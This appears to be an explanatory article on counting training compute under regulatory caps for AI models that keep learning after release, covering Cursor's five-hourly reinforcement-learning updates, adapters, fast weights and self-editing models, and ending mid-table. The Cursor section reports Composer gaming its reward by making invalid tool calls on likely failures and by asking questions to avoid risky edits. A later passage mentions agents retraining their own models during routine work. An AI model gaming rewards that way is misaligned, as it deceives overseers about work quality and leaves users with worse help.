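# Counting compute for AI models that keep learning after deployment

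## What does a training-compute cap measure?

A training-compute cap is a binding limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Researchers who want governments to slow or stop the development of the most powerful systems have written such caps into several draft treaties and policy proposals. A cap is fairly easy to apply as long as training finishes before release, because the developer can add up the computation used and compare the total with the limit.

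Now suppose training continues after release. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, a company trains a coding assistant with 9.6 × 10²⁴, four per cent below the limit, and releases it. The company then records which suggestions its users keep or discard, retrains the model on those records every five hours, and replaces the old version with the new one. Each round takes about one eight-thousandth of the computation used in the original training. After about ten weeks, the rounds together have used up the remaining four per cent.

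Has the company broken the cap? Each round of training after release was small, but the model its customers now use has had more than 10²⁵ operations of training in total. The figures are invented, but the schedule is real. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how the software company Cursor ships a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

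### Weights, training, serving and FLOP

An AI model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training means changing the weights. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. They release a checkpoint when it is good enough. Running the released model to answer users is called serving, or inference, and ordinarily doesn't change the weights. The model as first released is the base model, and any later change to its weights is an update.

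Developers usually divide training into pre-training, the long first run on an enormous body of data, and post-training, a set of smaller runs that shape the model's behaviour. Post-training follows pre-training, but most of it happens before the model is released. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, is part of post-training.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations over the whole training process, and distinguishes it from the computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed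 of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, the coding assistant's original training would take about fifty thousand chip-weeks, and it would take more in practice because chips in a real run never reach their rated speed.

### Six operations to train, two to serve

People calculate compute with a short formula instead of counting each operation. Deriving the formula shows why training and serving use different amounts of compute.

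Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight per token. Serving a model requires only this computation, called the forward pass.

Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how each weight contributed to the error. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out the sums for a single layer with *n* weights:

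- The forward pass costs 2*n* operations.
- Working out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can travel back to the layer before, costs another 2*n*.
- Working out how the error depends on the layer's own weights, which is what the computer needs in order to change them, costs 2*n* again.

The total is 6*n*, so training a whole model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, and serving *D* tokens takes about 2 × *N* × *D*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same arithmetic, counting one multiplication and one addition and tripling the result for training. The rule also applies to the kind of training that Cursor does after release. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies it at every step of reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts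 tasks and a score determines which attempts to strengthen) and adds up the steps.

The figure of six operations per weight per token is an approximation. It leaves out the part of the model's work that grows with the square of the input's length. Some models also activate only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for these Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts only the active fraction. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass when the computer processes many examples between one change of the weights and the next, but a table from Epoch AI puts the ratio at three to one for most layers when the batches are small. That would make eight operations per weight per token instead of six, which matters more for small updates than for big runs.

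Suppose the coding assistant has 100 billion weights, all of them active, and that its users' traffic comes to a trillion tokens a day:

| Activity | Tokens | FLOP per weight per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 16 trillion | 6 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| One update | 2 billion | 6 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| One day of serving | 1 trillion | 2 | 2 × 10²³ |

The company has 4 × 10²³ FLOP left under the cap, enough for 333 updates, which it would use up in 69 days at one update every five hours. The update row covers only the passes that change the weights, and testing each new version takes additional computation. Serving, which a cap on training compute does not count, uses as much computation in one day as about 170 updates, and after 48 days its total exceeds that of the original training. For widely used systems, cumulative serving compute can exceed training compute by several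 orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### Caps and thresholds

Writers use "threshold" loosely, usually for something weaker than a cap. Strictly, a threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties begin but training stays legal. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it.

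A training-compute cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for example, proposes a "pause button" that would block runs beyond a critical amount. Other proposals combine a cap with a lower threshold that triggers oversight. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) outlines a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on any training run and a public register for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and subject those above 10²² FLOP to approval and monitoring, though it calls both numbers thresholds.

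A cap requires a more exact count than a threshold does. A four per cent error can make a company file an unnecessary report under a threshold, but under a cap it can determine whether the company may train the model at all. A cap gives compute a much larger role than Heim and Koessler recommend. They want it to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and they argue that it should generally not determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take.

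### Why limit compute and not something else?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be capable of before it is trained. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned number of weights and tokens, and companies already do this because large runs cost millions of dollars.

Two leading companies have recently proposed measures other than training compute. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI suggested common benchmarks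 based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Both proposals may well measure danger better than compute does, but they require at least a partly trained model, so they cannot replace an estimate made before the training run.

Compute also loosely tracks capability. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

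Training compute has since become a cruder proxy for capability. According to a post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers have since found that a little reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. This is a problem for any cap that treats all FLOP alike. It is a bigger problem for a cap that leaves out updates after release, since Cursor's updates are also reinforcement learning, though they may not yield gains of that size. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap allows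 stronger models over time.

Treaty drafters may care most that big training runs are hard to hide. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece by researchers who consider a global pause feasible, estimates that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The coding assistant's original training would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 37 days if they ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed. One update would need about 225 of them for five hours.

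### What learning after release takes away

A cap compares a model's total training compute with a limit, and that total is final only when training ends. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison (usually around one per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model) and partly because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. Both reasons are sound for a model that its developer fine-tunes a few times. When updates never stop, re-measuring becomes even more burdensome, at nearly five new versions a day, but the compute used for updates is no longer small. In a year, the coding assistant's updates use 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22 per cent of the original training. The total also becomes harder to estimate in advance, because the company can work out the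 compute for the next update but cannot know how many updates it will make over the model's life.

The total also has to be assigned to a particular model. Before release there is a single final checkpoint, and all the compute went into it. A year later there are about 1,750 more. A provider also runs many copies of a model at once. Their number doesn't affect training compute as long as they share the same weights, but Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. If the company in the example gave each of a thousand customers one update of their own, every resulting model would have 9.601 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind it, which is under the cap. The original training and the thousand updates together would come to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over. Both figures are correct, but the first counts the compute behind each model and the second counts the compute behind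 all of them together. A cap written for one finished model does not specify which figure to use.

A cap also needs a line between training and serving, because it restricts training and leaves serving unrestricted. Inspectors need the same line because, as *Mint* points out, anyone training in secret would have to pass the work off as serving. The line is already somewhat disputed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement over whether compute thresholds should cover only pre-training or also post-training and inference.

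When a model learns from its users, the same tokens are used in both serving and training. The company generates an answer for a customer, which is serving, and hours later trains on that answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer has to generate such answers as part of training, but here they have already been generated for the customer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure form for AI companies that puts serving at 19 per cent of a company's compute and adds that the company trains on 2 per cent of that. If the 2 per cent is a share of tokens, training on them takes extra compute equal to 6 per cent of the serving compute, because training and serving use compute in a six-to-two ratio per token.

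Epoch AI's other method estimates training compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In its example, 2,500 days of work on one older Nvidia chip, at 30 per cent of rated speed, come to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a cluster both serves users and trains on their responses, this method gives the total compute for the two activities but not the share used for training.

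Anyone who drafts a compute cap for models that keep learning has three decisions to make. The first is whether to count each update as it runs, count updates only once those since release pass some combined size, or count only those within a fixed period. The second is whether to count separately learning copies, which may number in the thousands, individually or add their updates together. The third is whether to count updates at all, since each is so small and counting them all might take more effort than it is worth.

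## How do AI models learn after release?

A model can seem to learn after release even if nobody has changed its weights. Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that she is allergic to nuts, and in June it leaves nuts out of a recipe. The software around the model probably saved a note in March and added it to the June conversation, though the developer may instead have retrained the model. The user can't tell which happened, but only retraining uses the kind of compute that a cap limits.

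### Memory outside the model

Anthropic's Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. The software saves text from a conversation. When a new conversation begins, it searches the saved text for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Chatbots use the same technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, when they search the web.

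The record lasts until someone deletes it, but it affects the model only in conversations where the software retrieves it. The provider or the builder of an application runs the database on its own or rented servers. The retrieved text uses some compute because the model processes more tokens, but all of that compute is for serving.

Meta's newest models probably work this way too. On 12 October 2026, the company announced a feature named Active Memory. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes it as carrying context about the user across conversations and retrieving the relevant details. A shorter announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026), uses the phrase "bring back" for this retrieval. Both descriptions suggest stored records, but neither specifies where the context is kept or whether any weights change, so the feature's name doesn't prove that the weights stay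 frozen.

The limits of external memory give developers reason to change the weights. Mind Lab, a Chinese research laboratory, lists several in Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026). The model has to reread its records every time, and as the records pile up they take more compute to process and begin to contradict each other. A longer prompt also doesn't give a model a skill it lacks. Mind Lab would leave facts in external records and reserve the weights for stable, recurring behaviour, such as a programming team's house style.

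An experiment at Georgia Tech partly supports that division. Researchers invented 41 scenarios of world events between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have already seen the answers. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles, questions and sample answers about these events, and trains another model on them. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 73.67 per cent of questions correctly after this training, against 63.32 per cent with one of the best rival methods. The retrained models did especially well on questions that required connecting several events. They were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, where searching an external database worked better. The researchers haven't yet tried using Synapse to keep models up to date with real news.

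### Retraining one model for everyone

Cursor, the software company from the opening example, changes the weights themselves. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user will accept is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

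0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent. A model trained to maximise the reward therefore stays silent unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being useful. (The reward Cursor really uses also takes account of the suggestion's length, among other things.)

To improve the model, Cursor estimates how the average reward *J* would change if the weights *θ* changed slightly:

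∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model did, *π* is the probability that the model would do it, and *R* is the reward it earned. For each suggestion, the computer works out which change to the weights would make that suggestion more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results and applies the average to the weights, which makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

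Cursor updates its model so often because the average in the formula has to be taken over actions of the model being trained. Once the weights change, the old data come from a different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new one and collect user responses before it can take the next step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting that data took 1.5 to 2 hours. A developer using this method can't save up a year of user responses and train on them all at once, so a regulator should expect many small updates instead of a few big ones.

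The resulting Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Assuming the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks, reading files and running commands as it goes. Its cycle has four steps:

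1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing important has become worse.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

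Jackson and colleagues say that the five-hour cycle means the data comes "fully or almost-fully" from the version being trained. User reactions are still a noisy measure of quality, and each update needs a large batch of them to improve the model. Cursor accepts the noise because the alternative is to simulate users, and people are much harder to simulate than computers.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3 per cent. These improvements are modest, and the last concerns speed more than skill. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't report how many cycles the gains took, so outsiders can't work out how much one update adds.

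Composer twice learned to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't count against it. Cursor now includes those examples and penalises them. Later, when part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

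Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each such trick reveals a bug. This is reasonable, but Cursor trains on what its deployed versions do, so both habits probably reached users despite the tests before deployment.

An update of this kind changes the model for every user at once, and its effects last until later training overwrites them. The provider runs the training on computers it controls. Smaller companies can now buy this kind of training too. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an openly available model to their own software, collects data on how well the model performs, and retrains it automatically. Its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. The founders say that people keep control of the training, and that this is much safer than letting a model improve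 itself unsupervised.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Most developers still don't retrain a general-purpose model every few hours. One important reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new can abruptly erase what it learned before.

A model with a single weight shows how learning a new task can make a model worse at an old one. Suppose the model multiplies its input by *w*. An old task requires *w* = 2 and a new task requires *w* = 5. Training on the new task moves *w* to 5, which makes the old answers wrong, because the training did not measure error on the old task. A model with billions of weights usually has some setting that would work for both tasks, but training on new examples alone does not guide it towards that setting.

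Transformer reports that researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence it is worse in larger language models. An article by IBM sorts the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so that errors on the old task count again. Regularisation makes important weights harder to move; the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The third group adds weights for the new skill and leaves the old ones unchanged. In the one-weight example, the new task would get a second weight.

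Each remedy has a drawback. Replay repeats part of the earlier training, regularisation limits how much the model can learn, and extra weights make the model larger.

Cursor partly avoids the problem because Composer's new training data come largely from the same kind of work it already does. The tests before each deployment should also catch a serious loss of skill. The problem is harder for a chatbot that has to retain its knowledge of chemistry, its Portuguese and its politeness while learning from millions of unrelated conversations. Composer's ability to update several times a day is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose model could do the same.

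### Adapters for one user or organisation

An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two thin grids of numbers for each large grid of weights it modifies. For a grid with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights, the thin grids might measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 262,144 weights, 0.4 per cent as many as the large grid. When the model runs, it adds the output of the thin grids to its usual output. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, so nothing the base model learned is lost, but retraining the adapter can erase what the adapter learned earlier.

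An adapter lasts until its owner deletes or replaces it. Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train adapters for Gemini models, which stay on Google's computers. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers train adapters for openly available models. Fireworks AI can host hundreds of adapters on one base model and choose between them for each request, according to Founder Park. Someone with an open model and enough hardware can also train adapters without any provider seeing it.

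Transformer describes adapters as suitable for small updates but unable to handle large changes of skill. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, found in a 2025 article that in most post-training, adapters learn as efficiently as full retraining and reach the same final performance. For reinforcement learning, he found that even the thinnest possible adapter is enough. The two views are compatible if most post-training makes fairly narrow changes to what a model already knows. Learning a whole new field might still require training more weights.

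Mind Lab reports successful reinforcement learning with adapters on a model of about a trillion weights, using roughly a tenth of the compute of full fine-tuning. Its Macaron V1, released in July 2026, attaches four adapters of a billion weights each to a frozen base model of 744 billion weights, one each for conversation, computer tasks, programming and generating user interfaces. Mind Lab advertises the design as built for continual learning, though in practice adding a skill means training and attaching another adapter.

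In another Mind Lab experiment, researchers trained 198 adapters for one 30-billion-weight model, varying only the order of the training data and which parts were masked. A single adapter solved 36.44 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by one adapter raised that to 43.78 per cent, and a majority vote across all 198 reached 48.67 per cent. These are Mind Lab's own figures, but they suggest that separately trained adapters learn different things, and that combining them yields more capability than any one adapter's training would indicate.

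### Weights that change while the model runs

In all the cases so far, learning and use happen at separate times, if only a few hours apart. Fast weights remove the gap. They are a part of the model that changes while it reads an input, and researchers call the process test-time training. (Some writers also use that name for continual learning in general.)

Google's Titans design learns after release by updating a small neural network that serves as a memory alongside a larger frozen model (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, *Titans + MIRAS*, 2025). As input arrives, the system measures how far it departs from what the memory predicts. This measurement is a gradient, the same quantity used to adjust weights in ordinary training. When the input is predictable, the gradient is small and the memory barely changes. An unexpected input, such as a picture of a banana peel in a financial report,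 produces a large gradient, and the memory's weights shift to record it.

Adding momentum and a decay term makes this more useful. Momentum carries some of the surprise forward, so the memory also records what comes just after an unexpected item. The decay term gradually shrinks old contents to make room for new ones.

Test-time-training layers apply the same principle inside the main model. They store a summary of the text so far in the weights of a tiny model, rather than in a fixed-size list of numbers as an ordinary layer would, and update those weights by gradient steps as they process the text.

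Google's reported tests of the Titans memory measure recall within a single very long input, in some cases more than two million tokens, although Google calls the memory long-term. Whether the memory lasts beyond that input depends on the operator. The software can reset it for each new conversation, or it can save a memory for each user and load it the next time, which produces something close to a personal adapter that nobody deliberately trained. Either way, the memory changes on the computer serving the user, while it handles the user's request.

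*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) extends the idea from two speeds to many. Its prototype, Hope, has a chain of blocks that learn at different rates. Each block adds up its error signals over a stretch of input and then changes its weights once. For example, if the slowest block updates every 10,000 tokens and a faster one updates every 1,000, then over a million tokens the slowest block changes 100 times and the faster one 1,000 times. Fast blocks hold recent details, while slow ones hold more durable patterns.

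Hope predicted text better than a standard language model and beat test-time-training layers at finding facts buried in long documents. Gabe Goodhart, who leads the architecture of IBM's open AI work, told an IBM publication that these results don't solve forgetting, although spreading updates over several time scales may reduce it.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to close the gap. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) point out that forgetting can still happen in such a chain when the blocks update at the same moment. They propose a period in which the model stops taking input. Before a fast block changes, the computer adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It trains only those weights, until the model behaves as it did before the fast block's planned change. Then it applies the change and clears the temporary weights that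 the fast block had been using. The old knowledge is now stored in separate weights, so learning something new doesn't overwrite it.

When researchers taught models a series of unfamiliar languages one after another, models trained with standard fine-tuning lost the earlier languages, while those trained with sleep periods lost almost nothing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. But the experiments used open models of at most 8 billion weights, and the new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users. Google has not reported how much compute a sleep period uses, and no outside group has replicated the work. Forgetting looks manageable for narrow products and small research models, but nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model can take in new material of every kind for months without losing what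 it learned earlier.

### Models that produce their own updates

A model can also write its own training data. In SEAL, a method that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, a model reads a passage and writes training examples based on it. SEAL then fine-tunes a copy of the model on those examples and tests it. The examples earn a reward of 1 if the copy does better than the original and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write examples like those that earned a reward.

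SEAL requires a new round of fine-tuning for every set of examples the model proposes, and much of the compute goes into trial copies that are then discarded. Behrouz and colleagues say this is why SEAL can try only a few sets. They also warn that repeating the process risks catastrophic forgetting. Their own system uses a modified version of SEAL during its sleep periods, which first discards most of the examples that seem unlikely to help.

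In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues had a model edit its own weights without training. They gave the open model, which has 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace with gradients and training tools switched off. The model looked for patterns in its failures, such as answers that repeated one sentence until they ran out of space. It wrote new values into some of its weights, compared the edited version with the original on the same problems, and then submitted or withdrew the edit. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems it had never seen. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one chip.

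The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that every session started again from the original weights, so the abstract's claim that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions does not describe steady accumulation. Five of the eight sessions ended with no edit, and one of the three submitted edits made no significant difference. Smaller models in the same family either changed nothing or broke themselves. The evidence covers one family of models and, apart from a separate test in which the model repaired a damaged copy of itself, only mathematics problems. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November.

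In a related experiment earlier that month, researchers at MIT and their collaborators had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, edit the weights of a much smaller language model. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose about sixfold. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who took no part in the work, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training data included similar experiments by people.

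Both experiments matter for a cap even if the gains stay small, because the usual formula for training compute assumes a backward pass and these edits had none. Fan and colleagues used only forward passes, as serving does. A cap that counts only forward and backward passes on training data would record zero compute for a change that improved the model.

Researchers set up all of these experiments, although Fan and colleagues let the model decide whether to submit its edit. A saved edit lasts as long as the model's other weights. Such changes can also be less deliberate. According to a September 2026 news report, the AI security company Irregular found that agents can retrain their own models during routine work.

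### Does any released model learn from everyday use?

As of December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a Georgetown law professor's article on what such models would mean for regulation. Wilf-Townsend reasonably did not count Cursor's Tab, which does one narrow job, or chatbots with memory features, which he described as carrying stored information into new sessions rather than updating the model.

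His statement probably still held in November 2026. In June, Behrouz and colleagues described language models as "largely static after their initial deployment". A month later, Founder Park reported that no team had got a model to complete the full cycle of acting, gathering experience, finding a useful signal in it and writing that signal back into its weights. Thinking Machines Lab had just released Inkling, its first model aimed at continual learning, but it is meant for customers to fine-tune, and someone has to start that training. Search Engine Journal noted that Google's post about sleep periods, published on 27 October, did not mention putting the method into a product. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but none of this work is one.

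The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these sources is a statement by OpenAI or Anthropic about its own systems. Researchers who propose a new way of learning also have a reason to describe existing models as frozen, and Meta's account of Active Memory leaves open whether weights change. A company could retrain a general chatbot on its users' conversations every week without announcing it, and users would notice only that the answers had shifted a little.

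| Mechanism | What changes | How long the change lasts | Where it takes place | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Stored text, no weights | Until someone deletes the record | A database outside the model | The provider or the builder of an application |
| Central retraining | The weights of the shared model | Until later training overwrites it | The provider's training computers, then every copy | The provider, or a service it hires |
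| Adapters | A small added set of weights | Until the owner deletes or replaces the adapter | Beside a frozen base model, on the provider's or customer's computers | The provider or the customer |
| Fast weights | Part of the model, as it reads | One input, unless the operator saves the result | Inside the running copy, on the computer that serves the user | The serving software, automatically |
| Self-produced updates | The model's own weights or an adapter | As long as the operator keeps the new version | A separate copy that may replace the original | So far, mostly researchers |

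## How much computation does an update use?

Jackson and colleagues don't say how much compute a Composer update uses, but they do say roughly how much data goes into one and how long it takes. Other publications give the size of the model. That is enough for an estimate, but they describe the data so vaguely that the estimate could plausibly vary by a factor of a hundred. It also depends on what counts as training, because an update involves several kinds of computation besides changing the weights.

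### One cycle and one year

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its size as 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the same figures for Composer 2.5. Cursor collects "billions of tokens" in each five-hour cycle. As an illustration, suppose that it trains on five billion:

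6 × 32 billion × 5 billion = 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

About 180 H100 chips, running at 30 per cent of their rated speed, would finish this computation in five hours. Repeating it every five hours would give 1,752 cycles a year and use 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is a maximum, because five hours is the shortest interval Cursor reports for Composer. Two cycles a day would use 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

Different tokens activate different weights, so an update can change all 1.04 trillion of them. But a regulator who put that number into the formula would get 3.1 × 10²² FLOP per cycle, which is about 32 times too high.

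The illustration combines facts about different versions of Composer. Jackson and colleagues reported results for Composer 1.5, but the model size used here is that of Composer 2 and 2.5. Cursor's product page describes the same live training but doesn't specify a version. Cursor has also worked on newer models than Composer 2.5. SpaceX has bought the company, and the two have since released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. If a newer model had three times as many active weights, each update on the same data would take three times as much compute.

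### Compared with what?

For comparison, training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 32 billion active weights and 30.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says that the company first trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens of text. It then continued training the model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, followed by 700 billion tokens in longer sequences. The true total is higher because the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the separate training of the part that processes images.

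"Billions" could mean two or several hundred, so the table varies the token count tenfold in each direction.

| Tokens trained on per cycle | FLOP per cycle | FLOP per year | Share of Kimi K2.5's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3% |
| 5 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| 50 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 285% |

The figure in the lowest row is below "billions", but Cursor may not train on everything it collects. The total compute used for updates would match that of Kimi K2.5's pre-training after about three and a half years in the middle row and 128 days in the highest.

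Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, but most of the compute came from later training. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's own additional training accounts for 85 per cent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, according to the product page. If both shares refer to FLOP, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and Composer 2.5 about 3.9 × 10²⁵.

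Under a cap, the released Composer is the base model, and its total includes the compute that Moonshot and Cursor each used to make it. In the middle row, a year of updates is 29 per cent of Kimi K2.5's pre-training but about 4 per cent of Composer 2.5's total. Across the three rows, the share of Composer 2.5's total ranges from 0.4 to 43 per cent. These percentages are rough because Cursor doesn't explain how it measured the 85 per cent or whether that figure includes the compute for generating practice sessions. The number of tokens trained on per cycle is still by far the largest uncertainty, and Cursor could remove it by publishing that number.

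### Long sessions

The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it. In the forward pass, each token requires

2 × (*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

operations for attention, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The context length is the number of earlier tokens, and *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the lengths of the lists of numbers that the model compares and combines. In the Kimi K2 family these lengths are 192 and 128, and the model has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each. Every token therefore takes about 2.5 million FLOP for each token that precedes it, on top of 64 billion for the weights.

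Attention takes as much compute as the weights do when a token has 25,600 tokens before it. In a session that fills Composer 2.5's limit of 200,000 tokens, the average token has 100,000 before it, and attention raises total compute to nearly five times what the formula gives. Moonshot did most of Kimi K2.5's pre-training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, where attention adds only about 8 per cent.

The formula is therefore fairly accurate for the original training, but its estimate may be far too low for the updates. Jackson and colleagues say that most interactions with Composer are still short, so the error today is probably modest. But they expect agents to work for hours between user messages, and updates based on those sessions would use much more compute per token.

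### Which parts of the cycle are training?

The count so far includes only the forward and backward passes over the training data, which produce the weight change. The table below adds the rest of the update cycle. Its values for scoring, testing, rejected updates and total traffic are assumptions, meant to show how each choice about what to count would change the total.

| Part of the cycle | Assumption | FLOP | Relative to the weight change |
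|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 5 billion tokens, forward and backward | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
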